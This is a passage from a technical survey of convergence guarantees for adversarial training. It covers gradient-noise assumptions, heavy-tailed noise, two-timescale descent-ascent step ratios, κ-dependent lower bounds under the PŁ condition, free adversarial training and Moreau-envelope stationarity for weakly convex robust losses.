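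Expected smoothness still fails for the two-weight network. At a = 0, the loss gap and average gradient are zero, so the right-hand side of the condition is the constant C, but the left-hand side is b²/4, which exceeds C when |b| is large. Khaled and Richtárik's result does not apply because the losses have no single smoothness constant. Their second derivative with respect to a at a = 0 is also b²/4, which has no upper bound.

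### Variance that grows with distance

A still weaker condition, which goes back to Blum (1954) and Gladyshev (1965), lets the variance grow with the squared distance from the starting weights. *Towards Weaker Variance Assumptions for Stochastic Optimization* (Alacaoglu, Malitsky and Wright, 2025) shows that expected smoothness implies this condition for a smooth loss with a minimizer, because the loss gap and the squared gradient both grow at most quadratically with distance. The two-weight network satisfies it too. A similar network that multiplies its input by three weights does not, because its variance grows with the fourth power of the distance.

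*Lower Bounds and Proximally Anchored SGD for Non-Convex Minimization Under Unbounded Variance* derives the τ⁻⁶ lower bound for this condition from a loss with a long, gentle slope. A slope of about τ can continue for a distance of about Δ/τ before the loss falls by Δ. At the far end, the variance grows to order Δ²/τ². Substituting this for σ² in LΔσ²/τ⁴ gives LΔ³/τ⁶. The paper's method reaches this rate by pulling the weights towards an anchor point that it moves from time to time. Upadhyay, Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Beyond Bounded Variance*, reach it with one stochastic gradient per step, using momentum and steps of fixed length. The rate improves to τ⁻⁴ under mean-squared smoothness.

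### Heavy tails

Heavy-tailed noise has rare but very large deviations. The usual model bounds only E‖g − ∇F‖^p for some p between 1 and 2, so the variance may be infinite. Zhu, Xu and Ji (2026) show in *The Role of Gradient Modification in Heavy-Tailed Nonconvex Stochastic Min-Max Optimization* that, for the loss θ²/2, one SGD step from the minimum with infinite-variance noise makes the expected squared gradient infinite.

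Gradient clipping shortens any stochastic gradient longer than a threshold λ to length λ. With a suitable threshold, clipped SGD needs on the order of τ^(−(3p−2)/(p−1)) gradients, which is optimal. For p = 1.5, that is τ⁻⁵. Recent work has shown that plain SGD also converges when measured by the expected gradient norm rather than its square, but it needs on the order of τ⁻⁶ gradients for the same p. Zhu and colleagues proved the corresponding rate for SGDA without clipping when the inner problem is strongly concave. Clipping requires a well-chosen λ, whereas *Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noises* (2024) achieves the optimal rate by normalizing gradients instead.

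If the training set is finite, the perturbations are bounded and the weight gradients are continuous, then the gradient variance is finite at any fixed weights. Infinite variance is therefore an idealization of training in which a few examples have very large gradients, and researchers disagree about how well it fits actual training. *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found heavy tails in every configuration tested and reported that larger minibatches had little effect. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four diagnostics to image classifiers at the start, middle and end of training and consistently found light tails.

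The disagreement may come partly from how the noise is measured. *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019) found roughly normal noise for the AlexNet image classifier on ImageNet. Within a single minibatch, though, the noise looked heavy-tailed across the gradient's coordinates. Coordinates with different scales can produce this pattern even if the noise in each is normal. The case for heavy tails is stronger for language models, since *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) found them at individual coordinates while training a small GPT model. All these measurements come from standard training, so whether gradient noise is heavy-tailed in adversarial training remains an open question.

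### Generalized smoothness and single runs

*An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization* (Gao and Liu, 2026) obtains a guarantee for a single run under generalized smoothness, which is weaker than ordinary smoothness. This condition allows the gradient to change faster where it is larger, at a rate of up to L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖ for nearby points. The function e^θ satisfies it, although its ordinary smoothness constant is infinite. The two-weight network violates it because the network's curvature grows with b at points where the average gradient is zero.

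NSGDA-M takes fixed-length momentum steps on the weights and ordinary stochastic ascent steps on the inner variable. With probability at least 1 − q, it reaches an average gradient norm of τ using on the order of τ⁻⁴ log(1/(τq)) stochastic gradients. An earlier analysis by Xian and colleagues had a factor of q⁻⁴ (100 million for q = 1%) instead of the logarithm.

In exchange, Gao and Liu strengthen the noise assumptions. The noise in the weight gradient must never exceed a fixed length, and the noise in the inner gradient must be sub-Gaussian. The inner variable must also start within 1/(16L₁) of the maximizer, and strong concavity is still required. Their bound on the expected gradient norm is much weaker, of order T^(−1/7), because the expectation includes failed runs.

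Heavier tails also make single runs less reliable. *High Probability Convergence Bounds for Non-convex Stochastic Gradient Descent with Sub-Weibull Noise* (2020) covers noise whose tails shrink like exp(−s^(1/w)). For sub-Gaussian noise (w = 1/2), its 1/√T bound includes a factor of log(1/q), where q is the failure probability. For larger w, one term raises this logarithm to the power 2w. At q = 1%, moving from sub-Gaussian to exponential tails (w = 1) increases the factor from 4.6 to 21. The heavier-tailed result also assumes the loss has a bounded gradient, which is not true of least squares. The best step size depends on q and w, whereas for convergence on average it depends only on the variance.

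### Convergence to a distribution

With a constant step size, noise keeps the weights moving even near a minimum. Gu and Guo (2021), in *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis*, describe this motion with a stochastic differential equation, a continuous-time model that combines a steady drift with random fluctuations. To leading order,

dΘ = −∇G(Θ) dt + √(η/B) Σ(Θ)^(1/2) dW

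where W is Brownian motion, Σ is the covariance of the individual weight gradients on clean images, and G is the average clean loss plus a small correction for the attack. For the loss θ²/2 without an attack, if individual gradients have variance s², the weight settles into a normal distribution around 0 with variance ηs²/(2B). With η = 0.1 and s² = B = 128, this is 0.05. The distribution stops changing, but the weight never stops moving.

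Gu and Guo proved that their equation has a unique stationary distribution and approaches it exponentially fast. They assume that the drift has bounded length and that, for large weights, it points back towards the origin with at least some fixed strength. The quadratic example violates the first condition, since its drift −θ is unbounded. Gu and Guo suggest weight regularization to meet the second condition, but the usual squared penalty also has an unbounded gradient.

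The theorem also does not cover the training algorithm itself. Gu and Guo bound the gap between the equation and discrete training by a multiple of η² over any fixed length of time, whereas the stationary distribution describes the limit as time goes to infinity.

Their attack also differs from standard PGD, because it adds one shared perturbation to every image in the minibatch. After K attack steps, the resulting penalty on input sensitivity is approximately

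(Kη/2) [ ‖D‖² + (1/B)(E‖∇ₓf‖² − ‖D‖²) ]

where D is the average input gradient. For B = 128, the sensitivity of individual images has a weight of only 1/128, so a larger minibatch weakens the attack on each image as well as reducing the noise. If each image had its own perturbation, the same expansion would give (Kη/2)E‖∇ₓf‖² for any B.

### Measured noise under attack

Dabouei and colleagues compared gradient noise in standard and adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD attacks of different radii. The table gives their averages over training. The variance for a minibatch of 128 is the per-example variance divided by 128.

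| Radius (× 1/255) | Mean length of individual gradients | Variance of individual gradients | Variance for a minibatch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 4.25 | 118.1 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 5.10 | 118.7 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 6.09 | 121.8 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 7.73 | 141.7 | 1.11 |
| 8 | 10.04 | 185.2 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 14.21 | 253.5 | 1.98 |

The variance barely rises up to a radius of 4/255, but at the usual 8/255 it is 57% higher than in standard training. Under the theorem, keeping the noise term the same then takes 57% more steps if nothing else changes. σ = 1 was therefore reasonable in the numerical examples for a minibatch of 128. However, these variances are averages over the weights visited in training, and the theorem requires a bound that holds at all weights.

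The gradients grow faster than their variance. The ratio of the variance to the squared mean length is 6.5 for standard training and 1.8 for adversarial training at 8/255, so by this measure adversarial gradients are less noisy relative to their size. This ratio may matter more in practice than the raw variance, because Faghri, Duvenaud and colleagues (2020) found in *A Study of Gradient Variance in Deep Learning* that a normalized variance tracks the speed of convergence better.

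The two studies disagree about how gradient variance changes during standard training. Dabouei and colleagues cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 75 and saw the variance fall in standard training but rise sharply in adversarial training. Faghri and colleagues found that variance increases during standard training and is higher at smaller learning rates. A late rise in variance may therefore not be specific to adversarial training.

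Dabouei and colleagues limit the noise by clipping each example's gradient to length α before averaging, a method they call ENGM. They prove that this keeps the variance below 4α², but the tighter bound α² also holds because no clipped gradient is longer than α. With α = 5, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 46.8% to 49.2%, and robust accuracy fell much less late in training.

Clipping also changes the objective, so these gains do not show that noise was slowing convergence. Suppose one example has gradient 10 and nine have gradient −1. The average is 0.1, but clipping each gradient at magnitude 5 changes it to −0.4, which reverses the direction of the update. Clipping reduces the influence of the hardest examples, which may improve test accuracy even if it does not improve convergence on the original robust loss.

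In their study of the adversarial loss landscape, Liu and colleagues measured the length of minibatch gradients over the last 2,000 updates of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It was almost zero in standard training and grew with the attack radius. This length combines the true gradient with sampling noise, so a large value could come from either. They also shifted the trained weights slightly in opposite directions and compared the resulting PGD perturbations. These stayed similar along random directions but differed greatly along the direction of highest curvature. Such abrupt changes, which they call gradient scattering, can keep gradients large even without sampling noise.

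The little direct evidence on noise comes mainly from one study of small image classifiers, which does not separate the sources of variance. Liu and colleagues repeated their perturbation comparison four times to account for random PGD starts and found variances below 0.005, but these are variances of a similarity score averaged over the training set, not of weight gradients. To isolate the effect of the random starts, one could fix the weights, images and augmentations, rerun the attack many times, and measure how much each image's weight gradient varies.

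## Updating weights and perturbations together

SGD with an inner attack discards each perturbation after one weight update. When the same image comes up again, the attack starts from scratch, even if the weights have barely moved. SGDA keeps the perturbation and improves it one step at a time:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η_θ · g_θ(θₜ, x'ₜ)

x'ₜ₊₁ = Π( x'ₜ + η_x · g_x(θₜ, x'ₜ) )

Here g_θ and g_x estimate the gradients of f with respect to the weights and the perturbed input, each from a batch of M samples. In this simultaneous version, both estimates use the current pair (θₜ, x'ₜ). The alternating version updates the weights first and then computes g_x at θₜ₊₁. Below, ℓ is a single smoothness constant for f in both variables, and κ = ℓ/μ.

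### Why equal steps can spiral outward

The standard example of failure is the product f(θ, u) = θu, with no noise and no limit on u. With the same step size η for both variables, the updates are

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηuₜ and uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + ηθₜ

Squaring the two updates and adding them cancels the cross terms, so θ² + u² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the pair circles the origin once every 63 steps and ends each turn 37% farther from it. Unequal step sizes do not prevent this growth. If θ has step size a and u has step size b, then θ²/a + u²/b grows by a factor of 1 + ab at every step.

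Limiting u to between −1 and 1 stops the growth, but θ then keeps swinging between about −1 and 1 instead of settling at 0, where the robust loss |θ| is lowest. A smaller step for θ does help here. With b = 100a and small steps, the swing narrows to about ±0.1.

Downward curvature in u can stop the spiral altogether. For f(θ, u) = θu − (μ/2)u² with no limit on u, the best response (the u that maximizes the loss for a given θ) is θ/μ. Each step multiplies areas in the (θ, u) plane by 1 − b(μ − a), so the pair can converge from every starting point only if a < μ. When μ = 0.1 and b = 1, ℓ is about 1 and κ is about 10. Equal steps (a = 1) then diverge, while at a = 0.05 the pair spirals inward. Below a = 0.0025, the pair no longer spirals, and u follows its best response. At a = 0.001, for example, u settles to within 13% of θ/μ.

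In general, the perturbation follows the weights without spiralling when b/a ≥ 4/μ², which is about 4κ² here. The convergence theorems also use a step ratio of order κ².

### Tracking a moving best response

Two-timescale SGDA uses a much larger step for the perturbations than for the weights. Lin and colleagues analyze it by bounding the squared tracking error

eₜ = E‖x'ₜ − x*(θₜ)‖²

where x*(θ) is the worst perturbed input at weights θ. They assume that f is smooth and μ-strongly concave in the perturbed input, and that both gradient estimates are unbiased with variance at most σ² per sample. The step sizes are η_x = 1/ℓ and η_θ = 1/(16(κ+1)²ℓ). The argument has four steps:

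1. With the weights fixed, an ascent step multiplies the squared distance to the worst input by at most 1 − 1/κ, and noise adds at most σ²/(ℓ²M).
2. The weight update then moves the worst input by at most κ‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖, by the smoothness lemma. Allowing for this movement weakens the factor to 1 − 1/(2κ) and adds 2κ³‖θₜ₊₁ − θₜ‖².
3. The expected squared length of the weight update is at most η_θ²(2ℓ²eₜ + 2E‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² + σ²/M), because a tracking error of length d changes the weight gradient by at most ℓd.
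4. The robust loss falls by at least (7/16)η_θ E‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² in expectation, apart from an error of (9/16)η_θℓ²eₜ and a small noise term.

For κ ≥ 2, the first three steps combine into the recursion

eₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − 1/(4κ)) eₜ + 4κ³η_θ² E‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² + 2σ²/(ℓ²M)

Old errors fade at a rate of 1/(4κ), so each new error contributes at most 4κ times its size to the sum of all the eₜ. Moving the weights therefore adds at most 16κ⁴η_θ² times the summed squared gradients to this sum. Multiplying this bound by the factor (9/16)η_θℓ² from step 4 shows that the movement reduces progress by at most 9κ⁴ℓ²η_θ³ times the summed squared gradients. With the chosen η_θ, this cancels only about 8% of the guaranteed decrease. A weight step of order 1/(κ²ℓ) is therefore small enough, and the perturbation step, 1/ℓ, is larger by a factor of order κ².

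Let Δ again be the initial value of Φ minus its minimum, and let D be the diameter of the allowed region. Summing over T iterations gives

average of E‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² ≤ (128κ²ℓΔ + 5κℓ²D²)/T + 13κσ²/M

The last term does not shrink with T, because the ascent step has a fixed size and gradient noise keeps moving the perturbation. Lin and colleagues make this term small by using batches of M = 26κσ²/τ² samples. When κℓ²D² is small, the method needs on the order of κ²ℓΔ/τ² iterations, and so on the order of κ³ℓΔσ²/τ⁴ stochastic gradients in total. As with SGD, the guarantee applies to a randomly chosen iterate, not the last one.

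The constants are large. With ℓ = κ = 10, Δ = 2.3, σ = 1 and τ = 0.1, each batch has 26,000 samples, and the Δ term alone requires about 59 million iterations.

With batches of constant size, the same technique gives the worse rate κ³τ⁻⁵. Noise in the weights moves the best response, and the recursion adds up the squared size of every such movement, ignoring that random movements in opposite directions partly cancel.

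### Replacing strong concavity with the PŁ condition

Yang, Orvieto and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Single-loop Algorithms for Minimax Optimization without Strong Concavity*, removed the large batches and weakened strong concavity at the same time. They assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition in the perturbed input. It requires that the maximum exists and that, for some μ > 0,

‖∇ₓ f(θ, u)‖² ≥ 2μ [ max over v of f(θ, v) − f(θ, u) ] for all θ and u

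The slope can therefore be zero only at a global maximum. Strong concavity implies this condition with the same μ, but the converse is false. For example, −u² − 3 sin² u satisfies the condition with μ = 0.17, although it curves upward at u = π/2. The earlier loss θu² violates the condition at u = 0 when θ is positive.

A smooth PŁ loss can have many maximizers at given weights, but Ha proves that the loss has the same weight gradient at all of them. By Danskin's theorem, Φ therefore has a single gradient at those weights. Ha also proves that Φ is smooth with constant ℓ(1 + κ).

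Yang and colleagues let u range over the whole space, so their theorem suits an attack with a penalty on distance better than the standard attack, which restricts u to a ball of radius ε.

Without a unique best response, distance to it is no longer a convenient measure of progress. Yang and colleagues instead follow Φ(θ) plus a constant multiple of the loss gap Φ(θ) − f(θ, x'). This quantity is smooth, so the jitter in the weights cancels on average and only its variance adds to the error. They use the alternating method with a step ratio of 68κ² and shrink both steps like 1/√T when noise dominates. Smaller ascent steps average out the noise in the perturbations, which large batches did before. With one sample for each update, the number of stochastic gradients is of order

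κ²ℓΔ/τ² + κ⁴ℓΔσ²/τ⁴

if the initial perturbation is reasonably good. The dependence on τ matches the lower bound for ordinary SGD, but the factor κ⁴ is larger than in the theorem of Lin and colleagues.

Their second method, Smoothed-AGDA, does better. It adds a moving anchor z to the weight update:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η_θ [ g_θ(θₜ, x'ₜ) + 2ℓ(θₜ − zₜ) ]

x'ₜ₊₁ = x'ₜ + η_x g_x(θₜ₊₁, x'ₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + β(θₜ₊₁ − zₜ)

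Zhang and colleagues introduced the method for problems without noise. The extra term comes from adding ℓ‖θ − z‖² to the loss, which makes the problem strongly convex in the weights when the anchor z is fixed. The weights therefore don't have to move slowly, and in the theorem their step is 48 times as large as the perturbation step. The anchor moves slowly, with β = η_xμ/1600. The number of gradients needed falls to order κℓΔ/τ² + κ²ℓΔσ²/τ⁴.

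This count is for a pair (θ, x') at which both gradients of f are small. In the analysis of Yang and colleagues, turning the pair into a τ-stationary point of Φ takes a second stage of about κ⁵σ²/τ² gradients, which is negligible only for small τ. In a robust regression test where the adversary altered the target values of 1,000 synthetic data points, Smoothed-AGDA converged much faster than alternating SGDA with the same step sizes.

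### A matching lower bound for SGDA

The factor κ⁴ might have been an artefact of the proof, or of a poor choice of steps. In October 2026, Ha ruled out both explanations for the PŁ class. For any fixed step ratio and any schedule of steps that never increases, chosen in advance, there is a smooth PŁ problem on which

average of E‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² ≥ c · max{ κ²ℓΔ/T, √(κ⁴ℓΔσ²/T) }

for some absolute constant c > 0, once T is large enough for the right-hand side to be below cℓΔ. Reaching τ therefore takes at least on the order of κ²ℓΔ/τ² + κ⁴ℓΔσ²/τ⁴ gradients. This matches the upper bound of Yang and colleagues for the alternating method. Ha also proves the upper bound for the simultaneous method with a ratio of 16κ², so the order is exact for both.

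The proof treats large and small values of the step ratio ρ = η_x/η_θ separately. When ρ is at least of order κ², the hard problem has two parts.

In one part, the weights must cross a long corridor of constant slope G. If the perturbation steps sum to S, the weight steps sum to S/ρ, so the weights travel a distance of GS/ρ and the loss falls by G²S/ρ. Setting this drop equal to Δ gives a corridor that the method never leaves, where the squared gradient is ρΔ/S.

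The other part turns noise in the perturbation into a lasting error in the weights. Suppose noise shifts the perturbation by an amount r. The perturbation recovers after ascent steps totalling about κ/ℓ, but by then it has shifted the weights by about κr/ρ. The weights change slowly, so they need ascent steps totalling about ρ/(κℓ) to recover, which is ρ/κ² times as long. Adding up these errors gives an average squared gradient of order κ⁴ℓσ²S/(ρT).

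Larger steps help in the corridor but increase the error from noise. The product of the two bounds is κ⁴ℓΔσ²/T, which does not depend on S or ρ, so the larger bound is at least √(κ⁴ℓΔσ²/T) for any choice of step sizes.

For ratios below a small constant times κ², SGDA can fail even with exact gradients. Ha constructs a problem with two weights and five inner variables whose robust loss is a quadratic bowl. Before rescaling, the weights circle the minimum at a distance of about 1. Part of the perturbation stays a quarter-turn behind its best response, so the computed gradient is at a right angle to the true one, and each descent step moves the weights around the bowl instead of down it. The squared gradient stays above a constant times ℓΔ at every step. So no ratio of smaller order than κ² can guarantee convergence for every PŁ problem, although smaller ratios may work for many.

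The result also proves that SGDA is at a disadvantage to Smoothed-AGDA. With κ = 100, the leading noise terms differ by a factor of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The comparison requires τ² to be at most of order ℓΔ/(κ² log κ) and a suitable starting point, which Ha verifies for the hard problems. The comparison also includes the conversion to a stationary point of Φ, for which Ha proves a bound of order κ⁴σ²τ⁻² log κ, better than the earlier κ⁵. The theorem leaves open whether schedules in which steps grow or change sign could do better.

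### Why κ⁴ does not contradict κ³

Lin and colleagues proved an upper bound with κ³ for strongly concave problems, and Ha proved a lower bound with κ⁴ for the larger PŁ class. The bounds are compatible because Ha obtains the κ⁴ from problems that are not concave.

The extra factor of κ comes from how noise affects the distance to a maximizer. Under strong concavity, one noisy ascent step of size η adds at most η²σ² to the expected squared distance. Under the PŁ condition, the proof instead bounds the loss gap, to which noise adds up to ℓη²σ²/2. A loss gap of h allows a squared distance of up to 2h/μ, so the same noise can add κη²σ² to it.

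Ha's construction shows that this can happen. An error of ησ in one inner variable, s, moves the best value of another by about √κ·ησ, so the squared shift is about κη²σ². The slope in s is zero at the new position, so s stays there and the shift persists. If the loss were strongly concave, ascent would pull s back towards its single best value. But the loss is periodic in s, and a periodic function cannot be concave unless it is constant.

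The circling example also requires a loss that is not strongly concave in the perturbation. Its loss is linear in the weights, and if it were strongly concave in the perturbation, gradient descent-ascent with small enough steps would approach the solution instead of circling it. For strongly concave problems, earlier work that Ha cites shows that a ratio of order κ is enough near a solution, and that smaller orders can fail even there. It remains open whether global convergence for these problems needs κ², and whether κ³ is the best that SGDA can achieve.

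Lin and colleagues reach κ³τ⁻⁴ only with large batches. With constant batches, their bound is κ³τ⁻⁵, while Yang and colleagues obtain κ⁴τ⁻⁴, which also holds for unconstrained strongly concave problems. Ignoring other constants, the bound from Yang and colleagues is smaller when κ < 1/τ.

### Variance reduction and general lower bounds

Luo, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Recursive Gradient Descent Ascent for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Problems*, reduced the dependence on τ with a method called SREDA. Like SPIDER, it keeps running gradient estimates, but for both the weights and the perturbation. It refreshes the estimates with a large batch of order κ²σ²/τ² about once every 1/τ weight updates, and uses batches of order κ/τ in between. (The printed theorem inverts the size of the large batch, but the surrounding text gives it correctly.)

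Luo and colleagues take order κ ascent steps per weight update to keep the perturbation close to its best response. Over order κ/τ² weight updates, the refreshes and the small batches each use order κ³/τ³ gradients. Besides bounded variance, the theorem requires mean-squared smoothness in both variables and a loss that is concave in the perturbation for every sample. The constants are also large, with 1,024κ ascent steps per weight update.

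The table compares the main bounds. It omits ℓ, Δ and logarithms, and assumes that τ is small.

| Method | Attack problem | Order of gradients needed | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGDA | Strongly concave | κ³σ²τ⁻⁴ | Batches of order κσ²/τ² | Lin and colleagues |
| SGDA | Strongly concave | κ³τ⁻⁵ | Constant batches | Lin and colleagues |
| SGDA | PŁ | κ²τ⁻² + κ⁴σ²τ⁻⁴ (exact order) | Fixed ratio, steps that never increase | Yang and colleagues; Ha |
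| Smoothed-AGDA | PŁ | κτ⁻² + κ²σ²τ⁻⁴ | Second stage to convert the output | Yang and colleagues |
| SREDA | Strongly concave | κ³τ⁻³ | Smooth and concave sample losses | Luo and colleagues |
| Lower bound for a broad class of gradient methods | Strongly concave | κ^(1/2)τ⁻² + κ^(1/3)σ²τ⁻⁴ | Bounded variance | Cited by Ha |
| Lower bound for gradient methods | PŁ | κτ⁻² | Exact gradients | Cited by Ha |

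Under the PŁ condition, Smoothed-AGDA matches the last row when there is no noise, so only the noisy case can be improved. For strongly concave problems, the gap between κ³ and κ^(1/3) in the τ⁻⁴ terms is wide. SREDA is consistent with the τ⁻⁴ lower bound because that bound allows sample gradients that vary abruptly.

For a finite training set of n examples, *Faster Stochastic Algorithms for Minimax Optimization under Polyak–Łojasiewicz Conditions* (2023) extends variance reduction to PŁ problems. Ha lists the method's bound as order n + √n·κ²τ⁻², compared with nκ²τ⁻² for a method that computes the full gradient at every step.

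### One perturbation for every training example

All these theorems treat the perturbation as a single variable that every update can improve. In adversarial training, that variable is a list of n perturbed images, and the loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ f(θ, x'ᵢ)

For CIFAR-10, the list has 50,000 × 3,072 = 153.6 million numbers, or about 0.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. The standard random crops and flips can produce 8.1 million altered images, each with its own worst perturbation, and storing all of these perturbations would take about 100 gigabytes.

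The factor 1/n divides the curvature in each perturbation by n, so μ becomes μ/n, while the smoothness in the weights stays the same. Using these constants directly increases the condition number by a factor of up to 50,000. Scaling fixes this. If the method takes each ascent step on the example's own loss instead of the average, and the proof measures distance by the root mean square over examples, then the constants are those of a single example.

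Minibatches cause a more serious problem. A minibatch of B examples carries no information about the perturbations of the other n − B. To be unbiased for the whole list, the estimate must multiply the sampled examples' gradients by n/B and put zeros everywhere else. If G² is the average squared length of the input gradients, the variance of this estimate in the scaled problem is

(n/B − 1) G²

With n = 50,000 and B = 128, this is about 390G². Keeping the noise term in Lin and colleagues' theorem below τ²/2 would require a batch of more than about 26κnG²/τ² independent draws. That is larger than the training set unless G² is below τ²/(26κ), so updating every perturbation at every step would take less computation.

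An alternative is to take an ordinary ascent step on the perturbations of the sampled examples and leave the others unchanged. Without augmentation, these steps have no noise, since the input gradient of a given image is exact. But each perturbation is now updated only once every 391 iterations on average, while the weights keep changing. In the tracking proof, the average contraction weakens from 1 − 1/κ to 1 − B/(nκ). To control the tracking error, the weight step must be multiplied by about B/n, which increases the number of iterations by a factor of n/B. An epoch of minibatches then guarantees about as much progress as one iteration on the full training set.

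Variance reduction has the same problem. Because each sampled loss depends on only one perturbation in the list, SREDA's average smoothness constant grows by a factor of √n, about 224 for CIFAR-10, and κ grows with it. This more than cancels the savings that SREDA's finite-sample version would otherwise offer over full gradients.

By contrast, an inner attack does not need stored perturbations from earlier steps. Luo and colleagues report that SGD with an inner maximization generally takes order κ³τ⁻⁴ log(1/τ) gradient evaluations, so SGDA improves on it only by the logarithmic factor. But that count assumes noisy ascent steps. With exact input gradients, each attack needs only about κ log(1/τ) steps, and the convergence theorem for approximate attacks requires order κσ²τ⁻⁴ weight updates. The total is then of order κ²σ²τ⁻⁴ log(1/τ), independent of n. For strongly concave attack problems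 with separate perturbations, the known guarantees are therefore better for the inner attack than for SGDA.

### "Free" adversarial training

"Free" adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2019, reduces computation differently. One backward pass can produce gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs. The standard training loop uses only one of these from each pass, whereas the free method uses both.

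Free adversarial training processes each minibatch m times in a row. Each time, it takes a descent step on the weights and a signed gradient ascent step of size ε on the perturbations, then clips the perturbations to the allowed region. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation close to that of ordinary training. Each new minibatch starts with the perturbations left over from the previous one.

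Within a minibatch, this closely resembles simultaneous SGDA, and replaying the images avoids the long wait between updates. But the perturbations can take only m steps toward their best responses before the images change. With ordinary gradient steps on a strongly concave loss and fixed weights, m = 8 steps are guaranteed to reduce the squared distance to the best response by 57% for κ = 10, but by only 8% for κ = 100. The next minibatch starts from perturbations computed for different images, so little of the progress that SGDA relies on carries over.

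The theorems for SGDA do not apply to this method because sign steps can keep overshooting near a maximum inside the region, and because the minibatch is no longer a fresh sample after the first pass, so its gradient may be biased given the current weights. The method can still be effective, but a convergence proof would need to bound the error from taking a few attack steps while the weights change and then switching to new images.

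### A test on penalized robust training

Lin and colleagues tested two-timescale descent-ascent on the penalized robust loss of Sinha and colleagues, with a separate perturbation for each training example. They trained convolutional networks with smooth ELU activations on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. They set the penalty coefficient γ to 0.4 or 1.3, where the larger value leads to smaller perturbations.

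The baseline took 20 ascent steps before each weight update, with a step size of 0.001 for both. The single-loop method took one ascent step of size 0.001 for each weight step of size 0.00005. Over 20 ascent steps, the two methods therefore have the same total weight step size, but the single-loop method spreads it over 20 updates, each with newly adjusted perturbations.

The single-loop method reached higher test accuracy in the same time on all three datasets and for both values of γ, with the largest gain on CIFAR-10. This supports interleaving the updates in practice. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the experiments used a step ratio of 20, while the proof uses 16(κ+1)², which is at least 64 for any κ. The plots also show test accuracy, not the gradient of the robust loss, so we cannot tell from them how quickly either method approached a stationary point.

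## Convergence when the robust loss has kinks

The guarantees for SGDA and for SGD with an inner attack rely on strong concavity or the PŁ condition, either of which makes the robust loss Φ smooth. Without either condition, Φ can have kinks, where its gradient jumps. But taking a maximum over perturbations produces only one kind of kink, and that restriction is enough to prove convergence in a weaker sense.

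### Kinks that point one way

Suppose that, for every fixed perturbed input, the gradient of f with respect to the weights θ is ℓ-Lipschitz in θ. The loss then has curvature of at least −ℓ in the weights, so adding (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex. Maxima and averages of convex functions are convex, so Φ(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖θ‖² is convex too. This property of Φ is called ℓ-weak convexity. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) uses it to analyze training with a strong attack. Weak convexity holds whether or not the attack problem is concave, because the argument puts no condition on how the loss depends on the perturbed input.

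The slope of a weakly convex function can jump up but not down. For example, |θ| is weakly convex but −|θ| is not, because adding a quadratic, however steep, leaves the sharp peak at zero.

### Stationarity near a kink

The length of the gradient is a poor measure of progress for such functions. The robust loss ε|θ| has a slope of size ε everywhere except at its minimum, so the gradient is as long at θ = 10⁻⁹ as at θ = 10. Rafique, Liu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Weakly-Convex Concave Min-Max Optimization* that finding a τ-stationary point of |θ| for τ < 1 means finding the exact minimum. Gradient descent with a constant step size usually jumps back and forth across zero without landing on it.

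The standard remedy is to measure progress with the Moreau envelope,

Φ_λ(θ) = min over w of { Φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖²/(2λ) }

with λ = 1/(2ℓ). The quadratic term outweighs any downward curvature of Φ, so the minimum has a single solution ŵ. The envelope is smooth even where Φ has a kink, and its gradient is 2ℓ(θ − ŵ). If this gradient has length at most τ, then ŵ is within τ/(2ℓ) of θ, and Φ has a subgradient of length at most τ at ŵ. (At a kink, every vector in the convex hull of the gradients on its different sides is a subgradient.) So the weights are close to a nearly stationary point, though they may not be nearly stationary themselves.

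For Φ(θ) = ε|θ|, the minimizer ŵ is 0 if |θ| ≤ λε, and otherwise it is λε closer to zero than θ. The envelope is therefore the Huber function from the section on strong concavity, with λ in place of μ. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the envelope has slope 2θ between −0.05 and 0.05, so every θ within 0.005 of the minimum is stationary to within τ = 0.01. Training still uses the original objective, because the envelope appears only in the proof.

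### SGD with a global attack

Jin and colleagues analyze gradient descent on the weights with an attack that comes within δ of the largest loss in the allowed region at every step. They assume that f is smooth and changes at most G times as fast as the weights. If the minibatch gradients also have variance at most σ², their argument gives

average of E‖∇Φ_λ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + 2ℓη(G² + σ²) + 4ℓδ

where Δ is the initial value of Φ minus its minimum. Jin and colleagues state the theorem for exact weight gradients, which is the case σ = 0. The proof has four steps, in which x̂ stands for the attacked inputs, g for the weight gradient there, and d for the distance from θₜ to its ŵ:

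1. Using ŵ as a candidate in the definition of Φ_λ(θₜ₊₁) gives Φ_λ(θₜ₊₁) ≤ Φ_λ(θₜ) + 2ℓη⟨g, ŵ − θₜ⟩ + ℓη²‖g‖².
2. Since f is weakly convex in the weights, ⟨g, ŵ − θₜ⟩ ≤ f(ŵ, x̂) − f(θₜ, x̂) + (ℓ/2)d². The loss f(ŵ, x̂) is at most Φ(ŵ), and f(θₜ, x̂) is at least Φ(θₜ) − δ.
3. The function that ŵ minimizes is ℓ-strongly convex, so Φ(ŵ) − Φ(θₜ) ≤ −(3ℓ/2)d². The inner product is therefore at most δ − ℓd².
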